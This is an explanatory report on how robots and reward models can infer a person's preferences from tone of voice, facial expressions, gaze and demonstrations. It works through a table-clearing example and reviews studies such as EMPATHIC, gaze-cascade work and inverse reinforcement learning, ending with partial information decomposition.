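# Inferring human preferences from voice, face, gaze and demonstrations together

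## What does it mean to infer a preference from how someone speaks, looks and acts?

Preference inference means using evidence about a person to estimate what they want, so that a machine can act accordingly. The evidence may be an answer to a direct question, but often it is behaviour, such as how somebody does a task, their tone when they comment on it, where they look while a robot works, or their facial expression when the robot drops something. Each kind of signal is a *channel*, though research papers more often call it a "modality". The subject overlaps with robotics, machine learning and affective computing, the branch of computer science that measures emotional expression.

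"Multimodal" here means that a system uses several channels. The same literature also uses the word to describe a population with several distinct preferences. Poddar, Wan and colleagues develop methods for this case in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, for instance when some users want detailed answers from a language model and others want concise ones. The modes in their work are peaks in a distribution of tastes, and all the feedback comes through one channel, a choice between two options.

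A household robot clearing the table after dinner can stack the plates, bunch the glasses together and finish in one trip, or it can carry the glasses one at a time and take much longer. Its owner may reasonably value speed or care, and the robot can't tell which by looking at the table.

### Why a machine would infer a preference

The direct solution is for a programmer to write the preference down as a *reward function*, a numerical score for states, actions or outcomes. The robot then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total score. For the table, this might mean points for every minute saved and a penalty for every chipped glass. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide how many minutes a chipped glass is worth, and whether an heirloom counts the same as a cheap tumbler. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement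 Learning*, observe that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. They add that a true reward function may not exist where people can judge the result only by subjective and possibly inconsistent taste. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat even a hand-written reward function as just one piece of evidence about what its author intended.

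A robot could ask its owner what they want, but answering takes attention, and the owner has to answer in a form the machine accepts, such as a score from one to five. The manufacturer can't ask once on behalf of everybody, because households differ. Poddar and colleagues use the example of a robot that puts away dishes in kitchens that each owner organises differently. People also leave evidence of what they want all the time without being asked. Jeon and colleagues mention shoes lined up at an entrance. Somebody made an effort to arrange them, so the arrangement is a clue to what that person wants.

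### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) traces the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback to information retrieval, the study of search systems. A user gives explicit feedback by marking a search result as relevant, knowing that the system will use it. Feedback is implicit when the system infers relevance from what users do for their own purposes, such as opening a result and reading on. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to people watching a robot, who grimace and exclaim anyway, so their feedback requires no extra effort.

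Metz and colleagues instead call feedback explicit when a system can use it as it arrives, as with a button or a slider, and implicit when a statistical model must first translate it into a value. A spoken complaint therefore counts as implicit, even though the speaker meant it as a judgment. They record separately whether feedback is intentional, and give facial expressions and gaze as examples of unintentional feedback.

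This report distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback by the person's intention. *Explicit feedback* is a signal that a person gives in order to instruct or judge, and *implicit feedback* is a signal that a person gives off without meaning to teach. The same channel can therefore carry both kinds. When the owner says "no" to the robot, the word is explicit, but the sharpness of the voice may be unintended. Slowly and deliberately showing the robot how to carry a wine glass is also explicit. Quietly re-washing a plate after the robot has finished is just as visible, but it is implicit because the owner didn't mean it as a lesson.

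### What the sensors record

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a series of numbers, x₁ to x_N. A program can recover from these both the words and their *prosody*, which is how somebody says them. *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) defines prosody as everything audible in speech apart from the features that distinguish one speech sound from another. This includes pitch, tempo, loudness and the finer properties of sound that listeners hear as voice quality. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) shows that the basic measures need little arithmetic. Pitch is an estimate of the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the voice's sound wave repeats. Energy is the average of the squared numbers, Σxᵢ²/N, and loudness is the average of their absolute values, Σ|xᵢ|/N. Duration comes from the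 start and end times of each word in an automatic transcript.

Loudness here means the sound pressure at the microphone, so a person who turns away measures as quieter without lowering their voice. Speaking with more energy also helps a speaker raise and control pitch, as *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (2025) points out, so a rise in both loudness and pitch may reflect a single change in the voice.

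Prosody adds information to the words, at least for some purposes. Yadavalli and colleagues trained classifiers on speech from television and podcasts and estimated how much the audio and the transcript alone each reduced uncertainty about a label. For sarcasm and emotion, the audio carried more than ten times as much information as the transcript. For whether a sentence was a question, it carried only 2.4 times as much, because English word order already marks most questions. The classifiers were given one sentence at a time, so a longer stretch of text might have narrowed the gap, and none of the labels was a preference.

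For the face, the sensor is a camera, and the usual unit of description is the *action unit*, a coded movement of particular facial muscles, such as raising the outer brow. The codes come from the Facial Action Coding System, which psychologists devised to describe expressions objectively. According to *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), current software either marks each unit as present or absent or grades its intensity from 0 to 5. The OpenAHBU toolkit gives separate outputs for action units, expression categories such as anger or surprise, and estimates of how pleasant and how aroused a person's state is. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), a lighter tool, also separates action units, gaze and emotion. This separation is worth keeping because an action unit describes a movement, whereas "anger" interprets several movements, and a system that stores only the word can't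 reinterpret the movements if the label was wrong.

Gaze data record where the eyes are pointed from moment to moment, either as coordinates on a screen or as a place in a room. Laboratory eye trackers shine near-infrared light at the eye and locate the pupil relative to the reflection on the cornea, as *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* explains. They typically take 100 to 1,000 readings a second, according to *Comparing effect latencies in the visual world paradigm*. An ordinary webcam can be used instead. The most common program, WebGazer, finds the pupils in the video image and learns to map them to screen positions from the user's mouse clicks, assuming that people look where they click.

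The loss of accuracy is large. In *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026) tested 20 people and found mean errors of about 10 to 14 degrees, depending on the number of calibration and test points. This was roughly 8 to 10 centimetres on their 29-centimetre-wide screen. They ran the 2016 version of the program with a single click per calibration point, so a better set-up might be more accurate. With errors this large, a system could perhaps tell which end of a table someone was looking at, but probably not which of two neighbouring glasses. A robot would also need another way to calibrate, because a diner has no mouse to click.

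A *demonstration* is a sequence of actions by a person performing the task. It is recorded as an alternating series of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, called a trajectory. The states might be camera images and sensor readings. The actions can be as fine as motor commands to single joints or as coarse as "pick up the plate", and Metz and colleagues leave that choice open. Guiding the robot's arm by hand produces this record directly. If the person performs the task with their own hands, the system must first reconstruct the actions from video.

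At the dinner table the four channels might look like this:

| Channel | If the owner values speed | If the owner values care |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | A clipped "yes, yes" while the robot pauses over one glass | A sudden loud, high "no" as the stack of plates tilts |
| Face | Lowered brows during the slow, single-glass trips | Lowered brows when two glasses touch |
| Gaze | Glances at the clock or the door | Eyes that stay on the glasses until they reach the counter |
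| Demonstration | Everything goes to the kitchen in one armful | Each glass travels alone |

Each entry in the table has another possible explanation. Someone may watch a glass because there is still wine in it, or take everything in one armful because the kitchen is far away. The facial movement is the same in both columns, and only its timing relative to the robot's actions distinguishes the two explanations.

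### Emotion, evaluation and preference

Inferring a preference directly from a frown skips several things that psychologists distinguish, including emotion. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, defines an emotion as an episode in which most of the organism's systems change together: bodily arousal, facial and vocal expression, readiness to act, thought and subjective feeling. The episode begins when the person evaluates an event as relevant to their major concerns. Such episodes are intense, short and tied to the event, whereas Scherer defines a preference as a relatively stable, low-intensity judgment of liking or disliking that hardly depends on any particular event.

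The evaluation, which Scherer calls appraisal, is a judgment of what has just happened, and it comes between the preference and the emotion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* gives the example of two people who lose their jobs. One responds with anger and the other with joy because they evaluate the same event differently. In the table example, the owner cares about the glasses (a preference), so when two glasses knock together, the owner would judge this to be bad (an evaluation) and feel alarm (an emotion), and the owner's brows and voice would then change. A camera and a microphone record only this last step, so the system has to infer the earlier ones from it.

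Other causes can enter at each stage. A loud crash startles almost anybody, and because the startle response is a reflex that involves no evaluation, it is very weak evidence of whether the person values care over speed. A gloomy mood may show on the face for hours without any event causing it. Evaluations also depend on the person's current goals. Scherer separates the appraisal of a thing in itself, which rests on lasting likes and dislikes, from the appraisal of an event in the light of current needs. An owner who has always preferred careful handling may still scowl at a slow robot one evening when a taxi is waiting outside. The scowl is sincere and the evaluation is correct for that evening, but a robot that concluded "this person prefers speed" would be wrong the next day.

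For philosophers, preference is also comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", whereas judgments such as "good" concern one item alone. A frown when two glasses touch is like the judgment "bad", since it responds to a single event. To infer a preference from it, a system needs some idea of what the robot could have done instead.

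### From a signal to a reward function

Formal models represent the person's preferences as a reward function r that the system cannot observe. At the table, there might be two candidates for r, one that favours speed and one that favours care. The system assigns a probability to each and updates it as signals arrive.

For this it needs an *observation model*, also called the likelihood: the assumed probability of each signal x given a reward function, written P(x | r). For a facial reaction this probability must also take account of what the robot was doing at the time. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

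P(r | x) ∝ P(x | r) × P(r)

The belief in a reward function after the signal is proportional (∝) to the belief before it, P(r), multiplied by the probability of the signal if that reward function were the true one, P(x | r). Dividing each product by the sum of the products makes the beliefs add up to one. A signal changes these beliefs only if it is more probable under some reward functions than under others. If both kinds of owner are equally likely to startle at a crash, P(x | r) is the same for both, and the beliefs don't change, however violent the reaction.

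Everything now depends on where the observation model comes from. For deliberate choices the standard assumption is the *Boltzmann rule*:

P(choice | r) ∝ exp(β × r(choice))

People choose better options more often, but not always. The *rationality parameter* β sets how closely their choices follow the reward. When β is zero, all options are equally likely, so a choice gives no evidence about the reward. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in reward. If that product is 1, the better option has a probability of about 73 per cent, and if it is 3, about 95 per cent. Jeon and colleagues derive this choice rule for a person who settles, on average, for an outcome within a fixed margin of the best one, with a wider margin giving a lower β.

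In this formula, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices reveal only differences in reward. Doubling all rewards while halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a strong preference followed sloppily can't be distinguished from a weak one followed closely. A numerical reward also puts all outcomes in one consistent order, which real preferences may not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who cannot rank some pairs of options, and people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward function can only approximate such preferences.

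The rule fits demonstrations reasonably well, since a person who carries one glass at a time could have chosen to carry four. It fits frowns less well, because people don't choose to frown for the reward it brings. For involuntary signals, a system needs an observation model, either estimated from recorded reactions or assumed.

Such a model also has to state what people react to. The obvious candidate is the reward that the robot has just earned, but observers look ahead. Knierim and colleagues therefore compared teachers' voices with the *advantage* of each action:

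A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the total to expect from that state in general. The advantage is how far Q(s, a) is above or below V(s), which supplies the comparison that a bare "good" or "bad" leaves out. It depends on which policy, or way of acting, is used to calculate the expected rewards. Under the best possible policy, the best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, whereas under the robot's present policy an action can also have a positive advantage. Suppose the robot usually carries glasses in its grippers, but tonight it first goes to fetch a tray. It has earned no reward yet, because it hasn't moved or broken anything. But the trip already has a positive advantage if the owner values care and a negative one if the owner values speed, so a pleased murmur at that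 moment is evidence that the owner values care.

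## What does each channel reveal about a preference on its own?

To clear the table as its owner would like, the robot has to learn four things. The *sign* of the preference is whether the owner likes or dislikes what the robot has just done, and its *strength* is how much. The *object* is what the owner is reacting to, since the same displeasure could be about the stacked glasses, the noise or the delay. Because careful handling takes time, the robot also needs the *trade-off*, which here is the number of minutes the owner would give up to avoid one chipped glass. Researchers who study voices and faces have mostly looked for the sign, and a channel can reveal that without revealing the other three.

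### Voice

The idea of training a machine by tone of voice goes back to Kim and Scassellati (2007). According to Knierim and colleagues, a program in that experiment computed three acoustic features from 25-millisecond snippets of a tutor's speech and used them to work out which way of waving the tutor liked best. Knierim and colleagues asked the more basic question of which quantity in a task, if any, a teacher's tone follows.

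The researchers recruited 28 people and put them in 14 pairs. One member of each pair, the teacher, watched an agent move around a grid. The agent had to pick up a nut and take it to a squirrel without hitting any of three bombs, and the teacher could help only by saying "yes" or "no". The researchers told teachers that the computer was sensitive to how they spoke, and asked them to talk as they would to a two-year-old. In fact, the other member of the pair was steering the agent with the arrow keys, and could hear the teacher but saw an empty grid. The researchers used this setup, known as a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, because no suitable prosody-sensitive program existed and because teachers in early pilots had toned down their voices when the agent followed a fixed path.

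Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" more forcefully than "yes", with differences in loudness and energy. Pitch differed between the two words for seven teachers. A forceful voice is therefore some evidence of disapproval, though in this experiment the word itself already showed whether the teacher approved.

The results for strength were much weaker. The team compared each utterance with the advantage of the agent's move under the best possible policy. Loudness and energy had a statistically significant correlation with advantage for only three teachers. The correlation was 0.15 and 0.25 for two of them (1 would be a perfect match) and −0.25 for the third, who put more force into "yes" when the agent's move was poor, perhaps as encouragement. Pitch correlated with advantage for one teacher, while duration and repetition did so for none. No correlation held across the group.

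Even the positive correlations are hard to interpret. Before calculating them, the team multiplied each measurement by 1 if the word was "yes" and by −1 if it was "no". A teacher who said "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones in a monotone would therefore still have produced a positive correlation, so these two results may come entirely from the words. For the same reason, we would expect more than two positive correlations. Timing may partly explain why there were only two. The team had to reconstruct some of the agent's moves in ten of the fourteen sessions because the logs had gaps, and a teacher who says "yes" may be approving the last move or urging the agent on to the next.

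Knierim and colleagues also tested whether prosody helps a learning program. They used TAMER, an algorithm by Knox and Stone that learns to predict the teacher's feedback for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. One version learned from the words alone. In the other, the feedback also reflected the average of loudness, energy and pitch, relative to that teacher's usual level. Both versions learned from recordings of the four sessions with complete logs. With prosody, the program learned significantly more optimal actions for three of the four teachers, although the average over all four did not differ significantly. This result is odd given the weak correlations, and four sessions are too few to explain it. The recordings also couldn't react to what the program did, and teachers might not keep the same tone with a machine that was really learning from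 them.

It therefore remains doubtful whether the voice reveals how strong a preference is, although one person who talked while playing Atari games for the same researchers did raise their pitch when gains and losses were larger. A robot would probably have to learn how each speaker's voice varies, since a system tuned to two of the teachers would misread the third, whose correlation was reversed. Tone alone also doesn't show what the speaker is reacting to. A sharp "no" as the robot lifts a stack of plates could refer to the plates, the sauce dripping from them or a child who has just reached for the wine. Unless the words name the thing, the system can only guess from the timing.

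### Face

People make facial expressions whether or not they are trying to teach, but early experiments asked them to teach with their expressions. In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), an agent had to choose a grip that suited an object on the screen, a task based on the use of prosthetic arms. Whenever the agent did something wrong, the user pressed a button that gave it a reward of −5. A webcam tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the agent learned to predict from these points alone how much reward was still to come. A worried face meant that the user was likely to press the button, so the agent changed its grip before the user had to.

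In the hardest test, each of 15 rounds brought a new object. The agent that watched the face needed an average of 137.4 button presses in total, against 623.6 for an agent that knew the identity of the object and the grip but couldn't see the face. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of seeing the face, because the second agent identified objects only by number and so had to start learning again with each new one. When there were only two grips to choose from, the agent that couldn't see the face did better.

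Veeriah and colleagues also relied on a single, well-trained user and told them to make simple, repeatable expressions. That makes the expressions explicit feedback in this report's sense, closer to a hand signal than to a spontaneous frown. The agent learned to keep switching grips until it saw a "go ahead" face. It never stored which grip the user preferred for each object, so it would not have known which one to use once the user looked away.

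In EMPATHIC, Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who were not trying to teach. Training a network to interpret those reactions requires examples labelled with each person's preferences, which nobody can observe directly, so they paid people according to the outcome. In the first stage, 17 participants, most of them computer science students, each watched three rounds of a game in which a simulated taxi drove around a grid. The taxi earned 6 dollars for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants gained or lost the same amounts, which they held as poker chips. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research. The taxi kept changing its goal at random, and sometimes drove straight for the parked cars, so the cameras recorded reactions to both good and bad events.

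Software then extracted action units and head movements from the video, and a neural network learned to estimate from a few seconds of this data whether the person had just seen a +6, a −1 or a −5. Cui and colleagues deliberately gave the network no information about the game itself, so that it could later interpret reactions to a different task.

The face gives only a rough estimate of value, so the system uses the game record to identify which object the viewer was reacting to. It then considers all six ways of assigning the three values to passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. Suppose that the taxi hits a roadblock, and that the network estimates from the viewer's face a 50 per cent chance that the reaction is to a −5, a 30 per cent chance that it is to a −1 and a 20 per cent chance that it is to a +6. The probability of each of the two assignments in which a roadblock is worth −5 then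 rises from one in six to one in four, and the probabilities of the other four fall. After a whole round of such events, the system picks the most probable assignment.

Cui and colleagues scored the resulting rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for random guesses. They first tried to infer the rankings themselves by watching the participants' faces alongside the game with its objects masked. Their six scores averaged 0.21, and only one was significantly better than chance. The network also beat random guessing (p = 0.0024) when tested on new rounds from participants in its training data.

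In the second stage, ten new viewers watched a live version of the taxi game while the agent used the network to update its beliefs from their faces and changed its driving. In nine sessions it scored better than an agent that drove at random, but it became confident in only three that passengers were the most valuable objects. Because of social distancing, the researchers had to recruit friends, who took part at home with no payment and no practice round, so these viewers had less reason to care about the taxi than the original participants had.

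For the other test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort objects, with 2 dollars for each aluminium can put in the recycling bin and a 1-dollar penalty for anything else. The network had not been trained on reactions to this task. The team used only the network's estimate of whether each moment was positive or negative, averaged it over each arm movement and then over all the viewers, and ranked eight movements by the result. This ranking agreed fairly well with the movements' payoffs (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). But it pools everyone's reactions, so it is evidence about what a group of people with the same incentive wanted. A household robot has to work with the reactions of only one or two people.

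The face revealed less about the strength of a preference. When two of the researchers labelled participants' expressions by hand, the reactions to losing 1 dollar and losing 5 dollars were so similar that a single gesture could hardly distinguish them. Even whether a reaction is positive or negative is not always obvious. Frowns tended to accompany losses and nods tended to accompany gains, but smiles, which were very common, were not strongly associated with either. Some earlier systems had counted every smile as approval. Psychologists also disagree about how well anyone can read emotion from a face.

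Cui and colleagues also tried to predict advantage from the face, but their network did no better than always guessing the average. They suspect the problem is timing. Two successive moves can have very different advantages, while the video windows around them are nearly the same. Knierim and colleagues later adapted the taxi game for their voice study and chose advantage as their main measure, partly because of suggestions in the EMPATHIC work. Neither experiment settles whether people fail to react to advantage or the measurements are too coarse to detect it.

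### Gaze

Gaze shows which object a person is looking at, but it is less clear what it reveals about their preference for it. Shimojo and colleagues (2003) asked people which of two faces was more attractive and tracked their eyes as they decided. At first the viewers looked at both faces about equally, but shortly before answering they looked more and more at the one they were about to choose. Shimojo and colleagues called this the *gaze cascade* and argued that people look more at what they like, and that looking at it makes them like it more.

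Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) proposed a mechanism, the *attentional drift-diffusion model*. A person choosing between A and B keeps a running balance of evidence, which wanders at random but drifts in a direction that depends on the values of the options, r_A and r_B. The person chooses A when the balance reaches an upper limit and B when it reaches a lower one. The drift also depends on where the person is looking:

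looking at A: d × (r_A − θ r_B)

looking at B: d × (θ r_A − r_B)

Here d sets the overall speed, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of whichever option the person is not looking at. The lower θ is, the less that option counts, and at θ = 1 gaze makes no difference.

The formula implies that a system must know whether the options are good or bad before it can tell from looking time which one the person is likely to choose. If both options are worth r and the person spends a share p of the time looking at A, the average drift towards A is d × r × (2p − 1) × (1 − θ). Extra time on A therefore makes the person more likely to choose it when r is positive, but more likely to reject it when both options are unpleasant and r is negative.

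Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, looked for the gaze cascade in a task that developers use to collect preferences for training image generators. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, along with the prompt used to generate them, and pressed a key for the image they preferred while a laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze 250 times a second. They took about 11 seconds over each pair and looked at both images equally until the final second. When they pressed the key, they were looking at the chosen image about 80 per cent of the time.

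The last fixation predicted the choice with 76 per cent accuracy, and the full set of 23 gaze measures did no better. The first fixation had no predictive value. Without the last fixation, accuracy fell to 68 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Gaze earlier in the trial is therefore also related to the choice, but weakly. People looked at the image they chose for an average of 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13. A prediction from the last fixation adds little for a system that is about to receive the key press anyway. It would be more useful where no key press follows, as when somebody watches a robot at work, but those viewers are not choosing between two pictures, so the cascade may not appear.

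Gaze was more informative about confidence, which the key press leaves out. People rated their confidence after each choice, and they moved their eyes between the two images more often when they were unsure (0.38 times a second) than when they were sure (0.31). The number of these moves separated confident from less confident choices with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The strength of the cascade did not differ significantly with confidence. Repeated looks are therefore ambiguous, because people went back more often to the image they ended up choosing but also went back and forth more when they could not decide. An owner who keeps glancing at the wine glasses may treasure them, or may be unable to work out what the robot is doing with them.

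Recording gaze requires equipment and consent, so some researchers simulate it instead. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) worked with reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a language model's answers. They added an input they call GazeReward, which consists of estimates of how long a reader would look at each word of the answer. The estimates came from two models that other researchers had trained on recordings of people reading ordinary texts, not from eye tracking of the people who judged the answers.

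On one collection of human judgments, adding estimated gaze data to a reward model built on Llama 3 8B raised its accuracy at picking the preferred answer of each pair from 65.5 per cent to as much as 71.5 per cent. On another, accuracy rose from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent, a gain of about nine percentage points, or 17 per cent relative to the starting figure. But the prediction models estimate gaze from the text alone, so two people with opposite tastes would get identical estimates. The improvement therefore can't come from information about how a particular person read a particular answer. The estimated reading times may draw attention to words that matter to most readers. The study compares models with and without the estimates, and a further comparison using meaningless extra numbers would help to show how much the gaze estimates themselves contribute.

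When people do a task themselves, they look at the thing they are about to handle, usually before the hand arrives. *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this pattern to train a two-armed robot. Operators steered the robot through a virtual-reality headset that also tracked their eyes, and recorded 200 demonstrations for each of six tasks. The researchers drew a crosshair on the robot's camera images wherever the operator had been looking, then used the marked images to train a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second, much smaller network learned to predict the operator's gaze and drew the crosshair when the robot worked alone.

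Average success over the six tasks rose from 26.3 to 56.0 per cent. On the task closest to the dinner table, clearing and sorting seven items, it rose from 16 to 44 per cent. Folding a towel hardly improved. In a task where the robot had to catch a rolling ball, Zhou and colleagues also tried putting the crosshair in other places. The robot succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts without a crosshair, 10 per cent with one in a random place and 12 per cent with one on the ball itself. Success rose to 38 per cent with a crosshair where the ball was about to be, and to 52 per cent with one placed by the gaze predictor. With 50 attempts for each condition, the last two figures are too close to tell apart with confidence. The other results suggest fairly clearly that simply adding a crosshair doesn't help, and that much of the benefit comes from the way people look ahead.

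This kind of gaze identifies the object of an action very well. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), the instruction can be as vague as "handover the outlined object", and the robot uses the user's gaze to work out which object is meant and where to grasp it. In *GazeAct* (2026), the robot uses operators' gaze only during training. But gaze of this kind doesn't measure liking. An operator stares at a dirty plate because the next movement depends on it, and will stare just as intently if the plate is ugly.

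### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows what a person did, and the simplest way to use it is to copy it. In *behaviour cloning*, a network learns to predict the person's action from the camera image at that moment. But the recording doesn't include the person's reasons. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with a dashboard indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. Braking and the light go together in every recording, so a network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the traffic signals. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. More recordings from the same car don't fix this, because they all contain the same correlation.

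The driver's gaze can help here, because people who brake for a red signal look at the signal and hardly at the dashboard. Training already penalised the network for predicting the wrong action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues added a second penalty, which grows when the network's internal activity concentrates on parts of the image away from where the expert looked. They recorded gaze during more than 19 hours of play in 15 Atari games. In these games, the added penalty raised scores by an average of 13 per cent over plain cloning, and by 27 per cent when the images included a false clue, an indicator of the player's previous action. The larger gain is what one would expect if the gaze penalty steered the network away from the false clue, although results varied a good deal between games. In simulated driving, the gain over cloning was about 8 per cent on both familiar and new routes. Banayeeanzade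 and colleagues point out that experts also get distracted, and that gaze doesn't help when the network simply learns to repeat its previous action.

Even a perfect copy of someone's actions is of limited use in a kitchen with a different layout, so *inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the goal behind the actions. It searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that suits it. A typical program starts with a guess at the reward function, works out how somebody with that reward would probably act, compares this with the demonstration and adjusts the guess.

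Of the four channels, demonstrations reveal the most about trade-offs. Suppose the owner can carry all the glasses in one armful, which takes 2 minutes with a 10 per cent risk of chipping one, or carry them singly, which takes 8 minutes with no risk. Let w be the number of minutes the owner would give up to avoid chipping a glass. The armful is then equivalent to 2 + 0.1w minutes on average, compared with 8 for the single trips. If an owner who chooses well carries the glasses singly, w must be above 60, but it could be 61 or 6,000.

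A middle option would reveal more. If carrying two glasses at a time takes 5 minutes and has a 2 per cent risk, the average cost is 5 + 0.02w. An owner who chooses this over the armful must have a w above 37.5, and one who chooses it over single trips must have a w below 150, so the system now has both a lower and an upper limit. These limits come from comparing the owner's choice with the alternatives, so they depend on whether the system has listed the alternatives correctly and whether the owner judges the risks as the system does.

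Other ambiguities remain however many demonstrations the system collects. A reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since a person with no preferences has no reason to avoid it. Less obviously, one can alter a reward function so that it looks quite different and recommends exactly the same actions. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add this to the reward for moving from state s to the next state s′:

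γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for those from the first and last states. If Φ is zero in the final state, the expected total reward after an action, Q(s, a), falls by Φ(s) whichever action the person takes, so the ranking of the actions and the advantage of each stay the same. With γ = 1, for instance, one could add a reward of 10 for picking up a tray and a penalty of 10 for putting it down. A robot that only has to predict the owner would do equally well with either reward function, but someone who read the altered one to learn what the owner values would wrongly conclude that the owner enjoys holding trays.

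These ambiguities exist even when people act perfectly in their own interest, and people often don't. Bıyık, in *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, points out that programs need a great many demonstrations to learn rewards, and that people demonstrate unreliably in surprisingly many activities, including driving. To avoid concluding that an owner who drops a glass wanted it to break, the system needs some account of how people fall short of their own goals.

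Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed how much depends on this account in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour. Suppose the owner carries the glasses one at a time. The owner might value intact glasses and plan well. The owner might instead want the glasses to break, but plan so badly that every action does the opposite of what would break them. Or the owner might want nothing and carry glasses one at a time out of fixed habit. All three explanations fit every observation equally well, including any the system might make later.

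Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones, at least when an explanation's complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. A few extra lines are enough to turn a description of the behaviour into a habit without preferences, or to reverse both the reward and the planner. The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to separate what the person wants from a long list of human biases.

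The Boltzmann rule has the same problem. It makes the probability of a choice depend on β × r, which equals (−β) × (−r). A person who consistently pursues a reward therefore cannot be distinguished by their demonstrations from one who just as consistently avoids the opposite reward. Users of the rule assume β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. Few people would dispute this, but it rests on what we already believe about people and cannot be inferred from the demonstrations.

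This difficulty also applies to voices, faces and eyes, because a system can learn what a frown means only from cases where it has other evidence of what the person wanted. Cui and colleagues obtained that evidence by paying their viewers. They assumed that people would rather gain 6 dollars than lose 5, so they could label an event as good or bad before looking at any faces.

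## When do several channels tell more than the best single one?

A robot that already listens to its owner's voice could also watch the owner's face. How much this helps depends on how the two signals are related as well as on how informative each one is on its own. The face may add nothing to what the robot learns from the voice. In other cases, the robot can learn about the preference only by combining the two.

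Information theory measures the gain in *bits*. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether the owner prefers speed or care. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which a signal X reduces the uncertainty about the preference Y. A tone of voice that always revealed the preference would carry 1 bit, and a tone that was the same for both kinds of owner would carry none. A tone that indicated the right preference 80 per cent of the time would carry only 0.28 bits.

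### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed *partial information decomposition*, a way to divide up the information two channels give about a question. *Redundancy* (R) is information that either channel would give alone. *Unique information* (U₁ or U₂) comes from only one channel. *Synergy* (S) is available only from the two channels together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate synergy with two letters, one encrypted and the other explaining how to decrypt it, so a reader needs both to learn the message.

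The parts add up as follows:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

If channel 1 is the better one, subtracting the first line from the third gives the benefit of adding channel 2, which is U₂ + S. Two channels therefore give more information than the better one alone when the weaker channel has unique information, when there is synergy, or both.

| Example | Voice alone | Other channel alone | Both | Division |
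|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and face each always reveal whether the owner prefers speed or care | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 redundant |
| The voice reveals it and the face never moves | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 unique to the voice |
| The owner wants single-glass trips only if there is no hurry and the glasses are valuable; the voice reveals the hurry, and gaze the value | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.31 redundant, 0.5 synergy |

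The last row assumes that hurry and value are independent and that each has a probability of one half. A hurried voice alone is enough to answer the question, but when the voice is calm, the robot also needs to know whether the glasses are valuable. A glance that shows they are worthless is enough without the voice. The two channels are therefore partly redundant, even though they give information about unrelated facts.

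### Why the definitions compete

The three equations contain four unknowns. Measuring the information in each channel and in the pair determines R − S, which equals I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y), but not R or S separately. A pair with no redundancy and no synergy can therefore give the same measurements as a pair with large, equal amounts of both. Separating R from S requires a further definition, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

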